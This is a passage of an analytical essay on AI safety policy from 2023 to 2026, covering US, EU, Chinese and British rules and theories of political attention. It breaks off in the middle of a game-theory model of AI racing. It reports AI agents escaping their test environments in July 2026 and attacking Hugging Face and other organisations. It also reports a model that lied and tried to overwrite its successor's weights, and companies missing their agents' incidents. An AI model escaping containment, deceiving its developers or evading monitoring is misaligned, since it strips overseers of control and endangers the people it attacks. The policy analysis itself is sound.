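In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It would have barred states from putting new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of a state law like SB 53. In November Trahan published an outline of a different version with "floor" pre-emption, in which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws remain in force. For example, if Congress chose a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling.

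The rewrite came after the midterm elections of 3 November, which gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. This process, called recursive self-improvement, drives most scenarios of a fast takeoff. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

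A Democratic majority still cannot make law alone. Trahan would need either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. If everyone votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. At the start of December 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

### Europe's rules for the largest models

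The EU kept more of what it had planned in 2023 than the United States did. In the last weeks of negotiations on the AI Act that year, France, Germany and Italy wanted makers of general-purpose models to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The European Parliament insisted on legal duties and largely got them in the December 2023 deal.

General-purpose models had fitted badly into the Commission's original proposal. The deal gave them their own chapter and two sets of duties. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must do more. The law presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. A provider whose model reaches this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that its model is an exception,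 and the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

The threshold is a tenth of the American one. Llama 3.1, at about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, is well above it, but would have escaped SB 53. If training computation grows fourfold a year, the leading models cross the gap between the two thresholds in

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 4} \approx 1.7 \text{ years},$$

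or about 20 months. DeepSeek's V3, at about a third of the European line, is below both, though the Commission could in principle designate such a model and California could not.

A provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. The examples of risks in the Act's preamble include help with weapons, models that copy themselves, and unintended problems in controlling models.

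The Act is vague about how a company should do these things. Independent experts, including Bengio, set out the details in a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

1. The company writes a framework that defines levels of risk and says which it will accept.
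2. It tests the model against each of the four risks, normally with help from independent outside evaluators.
3. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards or hold the model back.
4. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release.
5. It reports serious incidents within fixed periods, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for some other harms.

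This closely resembles the Seoul commitments, except that a regulator receives the results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show by some other means that it complies with the law.

The legal duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them until 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation.

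Six days before those powers began, an EU law called the Digital Omnibus, which many people describe as a postponement of the AI Act, came into force. It delayed protections against everyday harm from algorithms. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit, moved to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys moved to August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, so the protections against catastrophic risk took effect on time.

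The European rules are the strongest binding measure in this history. They require companies to test and disclose, and the Commission can order a dangerous model off the European market. It cannot stop a company from training one in California, though losing Europe would be expensive. The Commission can also demand a model, but it has too few staff to do this for many models at once. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people. The British institute has about three times as many technical staff but no power to demand a model.

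### Beijing and Delhi

Chinese authorities have said more about frontier risk than they have required companies to do about it. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response. A national standards committee revised its AI Safety Governance Framework that September. The revised version covers the misuse of AI for weapons and the possibility that people lose control of advanced systems, but companies don't have to follow it.

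China's binding rules are stricter than any that American developers face, but they mostly concern matters other than catastrophic risk. A company must register a chatbot and have its safety assessed before offering it to the public, and the tests focus on forbidden content. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks but gives developers no specific new duty. On catastrophic risk, China has produced only statements and some staff work. However, the Chinese government can already require tests, and it could extend them to dangerous capabilities more easily than the US government could create a testing requirement from nothing.

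India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the Bletchley series, in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed a voluntary declaration, which was mostly about development, access and skills. Only a small part of it concerned catastrophic risk. The United States and Britain signed it, after refusing to sign the declaration in Paris. It committed them to less on safety than the Bletchley declaration had, and the head of the American delegation rejected global governance of AI at the summit.

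### After the agents escaped

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. About 700 agents, meaning copies of a model working on their own, took part. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations (Bloomberg, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). Nobody died, but these incidents fit the definition of a warning shot better than any earlier event.

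The European Commission was the first to have legal powers ready. On 24 August its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). These asked general questions about outside testing and monitoring after release. In early November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the escapes. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises them: how many incidents there had been, where they affected Europe, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

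Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted in Lisbon that the reports gave her an incomplete picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that her officials had learned of some from the press, and that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. A duty to report is less useful when companies fail to notice incidents.

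It is uncertain whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) calls the case the law's first test, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Act exempts research and testing before a model is on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The Council's text of December 2022 already had this gap. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. They expected formal proceedings to begin in December 2026 or January 2027. On 4 December the Commission said it had so far only requested information.

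Trump chose a voluntary approach. In June, apparently because of what new models could do in cyberattacks, he had already ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). This was much closer to the Biden administration's testing agreements than to Vance's speech. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. (The name does not mean that the accord is only about machines cleverer than people. Trump ordered officials the same day to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence".)

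Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out the accord's four layers:

- controls during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and models that enter other people's systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that reads the audits and sees that the company fixes what they find.

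The second and third layers resemble what SB 1047 would have required by law, and the first covers training, which Biden's voluntary commitments of 2023 largely did not. But nobody can enforce the accord, so on the scale of responses it is a statement. Trump called it "morally binding", and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditor and form the internal team by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

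Two other American measures are harder to classify. The FTC opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel documents and testimony. That makes the investigation the most coercive federal step of the year, although it rests on consumer protection law. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also warned against companies using safety to obtain rules that shut out competitors. Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is due to report on risks and opportunities by early February 2027. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the old American institute has been renamed again and allocated about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

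### Washington and Beijing talk

In late September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said it aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). In 2021 Yudkowsky had doubted that today's governments could set up anything like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. If it works, the incident channel would be a modest version of that hotline.

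Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The agreement he described is broader than the Lima agreement of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, but less firm because neither government put it in writing, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any form of "globalist regulation" of AI.

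The enforceable American limits on AI development continued to apply to China. Trump had loosened them in December 2025 by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but that none had shipped. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the department tightened the rules again to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad, and China objected.

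### Britain's missing bill

In 2024 Britain's Labour government promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models. By early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill, although demand for one had grown. In September more than 70 members of both houses asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a proposal by the MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence. The government answered that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In the United States, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for both a pause and a ban. A national ban would be enforceable, and a few years earlier hardly any legislator had asked for one.

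Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government that could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address. Four days later the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced a set of protective measures. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's safeguards. British law gives nobody a right of access to models, does not require developers to report incidents, puts no controls on training or internal use, and provides no power to stop a dangerous system. The committee's MPs come from three parties, including the Conservatives, so campaigners are no longer the only people making this complaint.

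Burnham went further in his statements than any of his predecessors. On 30 November he told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" because systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human involvement. He also said the AI Security Institute thought capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He wants developers to be open about risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. Countries would sign the compact at the G20 summit in November 2027. For now, Burnham has asked companies to cooperate with the institute, and they may still refuse.

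## Why attention fell

By late 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Britain were all talking about dangerous AI again, so the retreat of 2024 and 2025 was temporary. It was also narrower than Vance's speech in Paris suggested.

### What fell and what held up

Legislators kept talking about AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) searched 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments for words about AI and automation. The share containing such words rose from 1.06 percent in 2023 to 1.70 percent in the first four months of 2026. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* counts 1,557 mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, a rise of 21 percent.

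Neither count separates warnings of catastrophe from other talk about AI, such as complaints about homework. Chueri and Törnberg do separate out speeches that link AI with work, which grew from 18 to 34 percent of AI speeches. That implies that the other AI speeches rose from about 0.87 to 1.13 percent of all speeches, and talk of catastrophe could have grown or shrunk among them.

Official documents changed more clearly. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, produced a code of conduct for AI developers that covered biological threats and models able to copy themselves. Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the AI statement G7 leaders issued in June 2025 does not contain the word "safety". The leaders worried mainly about power grids and about people missing out on the technology. The statement was about prosperity, so this emphasis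 is unsurprising, and Kraus used to work for a group that campaigned for AI safety laws. But he finds a similar change at NATO, which wrote about the misuse of AI in 2024 and in 2025 wanted to "win the technology adoption race".

Congress is a mixed case. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) contrasts two Senate hearings. In May 2023, Altman proposed licences. In May 2025, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said that requiring approval in advance would be "disastrous". The institute, which opposes strict AI rules, chose one hearing from a Democratic-controlled committee and one from a committee chaired by the Republican Ted Cruz, so some of the contrast comes from the choice of hearings.

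Seven weeks after Cruz's hearing, a House committee on competition with China met to discuss AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and described "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control" (U.S. Congress, 2025). Another Democrat, Jill Tokuda, asked whether any state, including the United States, might lose control of a superintelligent system, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. The Republican Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". In Britain, the number of lawmakers backing a campaign for binding rules on powerful AI passed 100 that December (Friedman, 2025).

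Testing budgets also held up. The British institute's budget did not shrink, and the American institute's ended 2026 at roughly the level Congress had allowed in 2024. Attention fell mainly in what governments were willing to sign together and require of companies.

### A worried public with other priorities

In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov 2023). YouGov asked the question again that November, in late 2024 (reported in MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*), and twice in 2025 (YouGov 2025). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks answers to a broader question about harm and good, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) tracks feelings about AI in daily life.

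| Share of American adults who | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| are concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (late November) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | – |
| think AI does more harm than good | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

The Pew line stayed flat, while the other two dipped and recovered. The ten-point dip in fear of extinction is probably real, because it is well outside the sampling error of about four points for the smaller surveys. The six-point recovery in spring 2025 is less certain. Pew's question probably measures worry about jobs and fakes more than worry about extinction, which would explain why it shows no dip.

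On these figures, Americans were therefore least concerned about extinction a few weeks after they elected Trump. By June 2025, when Lutnick took "safety" out of the American institute's name, their concern had returned to its level at the time of the Bletchley summit, without any disaster, but the government's attention had not recovered with it.

Politicians could ignore this worry with little risk of losing an election, unless the race was very close. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and still ranked other issues higher. Only about 2 percent both thought extinction was likely and gave AI priority, which suggests that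 most of the voters who gave AI priority had some other reason.

### The election

Trump's victory almost entirely explains the end of the American reporting duty. In December 2023 he promised to cancel Biden's order, so events in 2025 cannot have caused the promise. The Republican platform repeated it in July 2024, and Trump kept it on his first day in office.

Kraus also explains that Republicans disliked the order, even though it dealt partly with weapons of mass destruction, because many of them took "AI safety" to be a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship on race and gender. Biden had put the reporting duty in the same order as his policies on equity and civil rights, and Trump revoked the whole order.

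The United States also applied pressure at the Paris summit. Torchio (2025) writes in *The Paris Summit* that the US delegation specifically objected to references to existential risk, and RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a *Times* report that Washington had made leaving them out a condition. The timing is consistent with this, since the leaked draft dates from ten days after Trump's inauguration.

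But France had begun planning an "action" summit well before Trump won, and it had changed its mind about regulation even earlier. In 2022 it proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models. About eighteen months later, a year before the US presidential election, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them.

Other signs of retreat came before the election. Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 about five weeks before it. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) appeared that June. Torchio thinks public interest was already declining when governments met in Seoul in May. In *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), the industry coalition Chamber of Progress examined 28 congressional hearings from that year and found that members moved over the year from discussing a new federal agency for AI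 to discussing separate rules for particular sectors. The coalition preferred that outcome, so its reading deserves some caution, but Congress did not create the agency.

### Lobbying and money

The best-documented case of industry influence comes from France. Cédric O, a former digital minister under Macron, had helped found Mistral, which raised €105 million in June 2023. That year he warned that the AI Act "could kill Mistral". Kraus thinks this makes France's change of position easier to understand, and the timing is consistent with that. The influence depended on access to the government and national pride in a promising company, which lobbying budgets don't measure.

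American political spending fits the sequence less well. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, a large increase but a small amount by Washington's standards. Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying across all issues in 2024. The biggest sum aimed directly at AI politics came from Leading the Future, a campaign group that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched with more than $100 million in August 2025. By then Trump had revoked Biden's AI order and the British and American AI safety institutes had been renamed, so the group's money can't have started the retreat, though it could help sustain it.

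Elon Musk spent over $250 million in 2024 to help elect Trump and other Republicans. He had also signed the pause letter and supported SB 1047, so his spending is poor evidence that the industry was paying to avoid safety rules. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analysed 14 texts by powerful people in AI and found that their faith in technology generally rose after ChatGPT, but their views also diverged.

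People worried about extinction also had money, and they did not run out of it in 2024. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions over $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received. The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin donated it in 2021, though the paper dates it to 2024, when Politico reported it. A nonprofit's endowment is not comparable with a year's lobbying spending, and much of this money may never be spent on lobbying.

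Lobbying explains particular compromises better than the general fall in attention. Wiener weakened SB 1047 after companies complained, and their opposition made it politically easier for Newsom to veto the bill. R Street suggests that government also influenced the companies, with executives changing their tone because the White House had changed. But OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 before the election, so Altman was not simply following Trump.

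### China and DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1, a Chinese reasoning model that performed close to the best American ones, on 20 January 2025, the same day Trump revoked Biden's order. The release came too late to explain the revocation, the veto or France's turn. A week after the release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value, and the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

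DeepSeek's R1 model may have influenced the policy debates that followed. *The trends that shaped the Paris AI Action Summit* (Ross, 2025) argues that R1 made advanced AI look cheaper to build, so countries such as India, which co-chaired the summit, saw a chance to compete and warned against heavy global regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how companies used the rivalry with China when they advised the White House on its action plan that spring. OpenAI, for example, warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The paper calls the appeal to national security a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation".

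Several politicians resisted the pressure from rivalry with China. Newsom and Hochul both signed laws on frontier models after DeepSeek, and 99 senators voted to let states go on regulating. The rivalry also did not stop Biden from imposing the reporting duty a year after he restricted chip exports to China. Since this pressure was present both when attention rose and when it fell, some other change must explain why the rivalry mattered more in 2025.

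The change of party probably explains part of the decline. Chamber of Progress found that Republicans were already far more likely than Democrats to cite China in the AI hearings of 2023, and in 2025 they controlled the White House and both chambers. Even then, rivalry with China did not always keep catastrophic risk from being discussed. Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda raised loss of control at a hearing about China, and the possibility that a Chinese system could escape its makers' control made them more worried.

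### Growth

When Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her September 2023 speech, she also announced that Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, would write a report on European competitiveness. He delivered it a year later, two months before Trump's election, and it blamed regulation for some of Europe's weakness in technology. European leaders had wanted growth throughout, but it became a higher priority as the economy disappointed and AI began to look useful.

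Britain followed a similar path. The Labour government published an AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office and DeepSeek released R1. Ross says politicians everywhere moved from extreme risks to economic opportunity because they needed growth and better public services. His consultancy, Public First, had worked with Microsoft on a study that found digital technologies could add £550 billion to GDP by 2035, and with Google Cloud on how AI might free up time for family doctors, teachers and police officers. His account is plausible, but his clients had helped to pay for some of the work promoting the optimism he describes.

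This explanation also accounts for the fall in attention in countries where the American election cannot explain it. It fits what the British government did, too. Ministers kept the institute, which cost them little, but delayed a promised law on frontier AI that might have discouraged investors.

### No disaster

Hundreds of millions of people used GPT-4 and its rivals, and no catastrophe followed. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues from this kind of experience that everyone should become more sceptical of near-term catastrophe. It claims that in sixty years of AI research, nobody has observed machines improving themselves recursively or strategically pursuing goals of their own.

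How far one should update depends on what the pessimists had predicted. Suppose somebody in 2023 gave equal odds to two views. On one, AI will eventually cause a catastrophe, with a 5 percent chance that it happens by the end of 2025. On the other, it never will. After a quiet 2025, the probability of the first view should be

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.49.$$

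It has fallen by about one percentage point. The pessimists mostly expected disaster from systems far beyond GPT-4, so the quiet years should have changed few minds. (The incidents of July 2026 have since weakened the paper's factual claim as well.)

People do not usually reason this way, and the dip in fear of extinction by late 2024 suggests that many had relaxed. Kraus cites Ipsos polls in which optimism about AI products rose by ten points in France and Germany between 2022 and 2024, and by four in the United States. Some experts thought a shift of attention was sensible. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) approved of the change in Paris "for the time being", but predicted that protective measures would become necessary later.

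Fading alarm explains the gradual loss of interest during 2024. It does not explain why Britain and the United States differed so much in 2025, when people in both countries had seen the same harmless chatbots, or why Americans became more afraid again that spring.

### Two models of political attention

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", using American concern about the environment as his main example. It has five stages:

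1. Experts know about a problem, but the public takes little notice.
2. Some event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem.
3. They realise what a solution would cost, and how many people benefit from things as they are.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored.
5. The issue gets less attention than at its peak but more than before the cycle began. Organisations created in the second stage carry on, and interest revives from time to time.

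Downs's model, applied to AI, predicts that attention would decline after 2023 whoever won the election. Much of the record fits the model. Congress lost interest in creating a new agency within a year, the argument over SB 1047 was largely about costs, and the institutes survived under new names. Attention later revived. In April 2026, before the OpenAI agents escaped, a House subcommittee held a general discussion of AI that turned to fears of "destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026).

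The model fits public opinion less well, even though public opinion was Downs's subject. He thought politicians lose interest because voters do. But Pew found no decline among voters, and the decline YouGov found had largely reversed while the government was still removing its safety language. Downs also expected programmes to continue after the excitement that created them faded, but the reporting duty ended in a day.

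The political scientist John Kingdon offered a different model in 1984, after interviewing people who worked on American health and transport policy. He distinguished three "streams" that move more or less independently: problems that officials notice, policies that specialists have ready, and politics, which includes elections and the national mood. A "policy window" opens when an event in the problem or political stream gives advocates a chance to join all three. Windows close quickly, and a change of personnel can close them.

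In Kingdon's model, a policy window opened because ChatGPT put the problem in front of officials, advocates had compute thresholds and model testing ready, and Biden was willing to act. The window in Congress closed before a law passed. Trump's arrival then opened another for people who were ready to repeal Biden's policy. The model fits the abrupt end of the reporting duty well. It also fits California passing a law while Washington retreated, since each government has its own politics.

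It also fits September 2026. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report that Cruz was negotiating an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune. Semafor's sources said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to extinction. Cruz had chaired the "Winning the AI Race" hearing sixteen months earlier, with no election in between.

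The weakness of Kingdon's model is that it rules out very little. Almost any sequence of events can be described afterward as windows opening and closing, and nobody could have used the model in 2023 to predict how long this window would last. Downs made a prediction that could more easily have been proved wrong, and it was right in general outline.

### One election or lasting pressures

If Kamala Harris had won in 2024, she would very likely have kept Biden's order, since she had announced the American institute herself. The Commerce Department could then have finalised its rule, and xAI would have had to report on Grok 3. That part of the retreat came from one election, and a later president could reverse it as quickly as Trump reversed Biden's policy.

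As president, Harris would have had no say over Newsom's veto, France's summit or Britain's lack of an AI bill. She would have faced the same Chinese competition and the same AI companies, and probably a Congress no keener to legislate. A Democrat held back in California, a centrist in France and a Labour government in Britain, so the pressures on them did not come from a single party or ideology.

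Holding office may be one of those pressures. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to present AI's effect on work as an opportunity, and to favour promoting AI over restricting it, after controlling for ideology, country and year. Their result is about jobs, and it doesn't prove that winning power changes anyone's mind. But Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models while in opposition, and more than two years after taking office it had not introduced a bill.

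## Does the sequence confirm or refute the forecast?

People who followed these events closely have drawn conflicting conclusions, each of which fits part of the record. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that humanity was still not taking the danger seriously. A group made up mostly of philosophers argued in 2026 that fear of losing control of AI already shapes what states do. Some American policy analysts thought governments had corrected a mistake by retreating from the issue.

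### The case that the pessimists were right

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill every human. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, they recall that around 2010 people sometimes argued that the world would surely take notice if anybody caught an AI lying to its creators or trying to escape. By August 2025 researchers had caught models doing both, mostly in laboratory tests. One version of OpenAI's o1 had lied and tried to overwrite its successor's weights. Yudkowsky and Soares describe humanity's response as "a collective shrug".

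Yudkowsky and Soares think people shrug off warning signs because the signs first appear in their least worrying form. The model misbehaves only rarely, the scenario is contrived, and perhaps the model was playing a role. By the time a later model misbehaves more seriously, people are used to such reports. The two writers call this the Lemoine effect, after a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient.

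They don't count on a real disaster to help either. An AI that makes a clumsy, survivable mistake is almost certainly not a superintelligence, so people can draw some other lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, AI companies might answer that they must hurry to build AI that defends against pandemics.

Besides COVID, which Soares had already used in 2022, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States then toppled the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse. They think politicians might use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, if people in government have prepared for it. In 2013 Yudkowsky had complained that leaders would use a startling event to justify whatever they already favoured, but by 2025 he and Soares were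 hoping to benefit from that habit.

Much of the record supports the forecast. Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers lasted less than fifteen months. Legislators in California and New York voted to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but both governors rejected the bans. At the end of 2026, no AI law in the United States, Britain or the EU let an official stop a company from training a model.

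But "shrug" overstated governments' indifference even in August 2025, when the EU's duties on the largest models began and Britain had just announced a fund for research on controlling advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about how people react to misbehaving models, and they don't mention Biden's order or Bletchley. Anyone arguing that events vindicated the forecast has to explain those government actions in 2023 as well as the retreat in 2025.

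They also wrote that when AIs tried a little harder to escape, it wouldn't be news, but the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, say that agents had begun breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, and they complain that the company's disclosure at the end of July was only partial. That delay is a problem for anyone who relies on warning shots, because governments can't respond to incidents they haven't heard about.

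Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026), the post had more than 150 million views. Evan Hubinger, who by then also worked at Anthropic, replied that he personally put the risk above 10 percent within a decade. In 2022 Hubinger had suggested that warning shots would mainly persuade companies and scientists, but in this case a company scientist's alarm reached Congress.

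In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast episode recorded after the midterm elections, Wiblin thinks the hacks and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action. He also cites polling in which 67 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. But he doubts that Congress could override Trump's veto of a strong bill without another shock at least as large. If he is right, Soares underestimated how much a warning shot can change, though Soares could reply that two warning shots had not produced a law.

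### The case that they were wrong

In 2023 Matthew Barnett predicted that governments would tighten their rules as AI improved and people grew more afraid of it. When a critic proposed forecasts about public opinion, Barnett preferred to be judged on the strictness, quality and scope of the rules. That is a fair test, and his prediction does better on it than the word "retreat" suggests.

At the end of 2023, Biden's reporting requirement was the only binding duty on frontier developers in the United States, Britain or the EU that dealt directly with catastrophic risk. Three years later, the EU and California have rules that require more and cover more, and New York's start in January 2027. It is harder to say whether the rules are good.

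American federal policy moved in the opposite direction. Models improved throughout 2024 and early 2025, and Americans' fear of extinction was rising again by that spring, but the federal government removed its reporting requirement and put nothing binding in its place. Barnett's theory fits the whole period, and governments taken together, better than it fits any particular year or country.

Barnett wrote about the pessimists again in November 2025, with two colleagues at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory that training gives AI alien goals "only ever explains data after the fact". They don't discuss governments or Barnett's 2023 forecast, but one can also ask whether a political forecast could be proved wrong. Events could have refuted Yudkowsky's 2021 comparison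 with pandemics and his doubt that governments would set up a hotline, but they can't refute a forecast that governments will do too little until people agree on how much is enough.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make the most systematic argument that fear of losing control moves states. In their model, two rival states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it does win. The authors take that figure loosely from surveys of AI researchers. A state whose rival is pausing does better to pause too if

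$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)P_{\text{lose}}-1.$$

Here $C$ is the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against the benefit of winning safely. $W$ is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and $s$ is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, here 0.85. The term $\sigma$ stands for uncertainty about the technology, and $P_{\text{lose}}$ is the state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with $\sigma = 0.1$, the right-hand side is

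$$\frac{1}{0.15}\times 0.777\times 0.5-1\approx 1.6.$$

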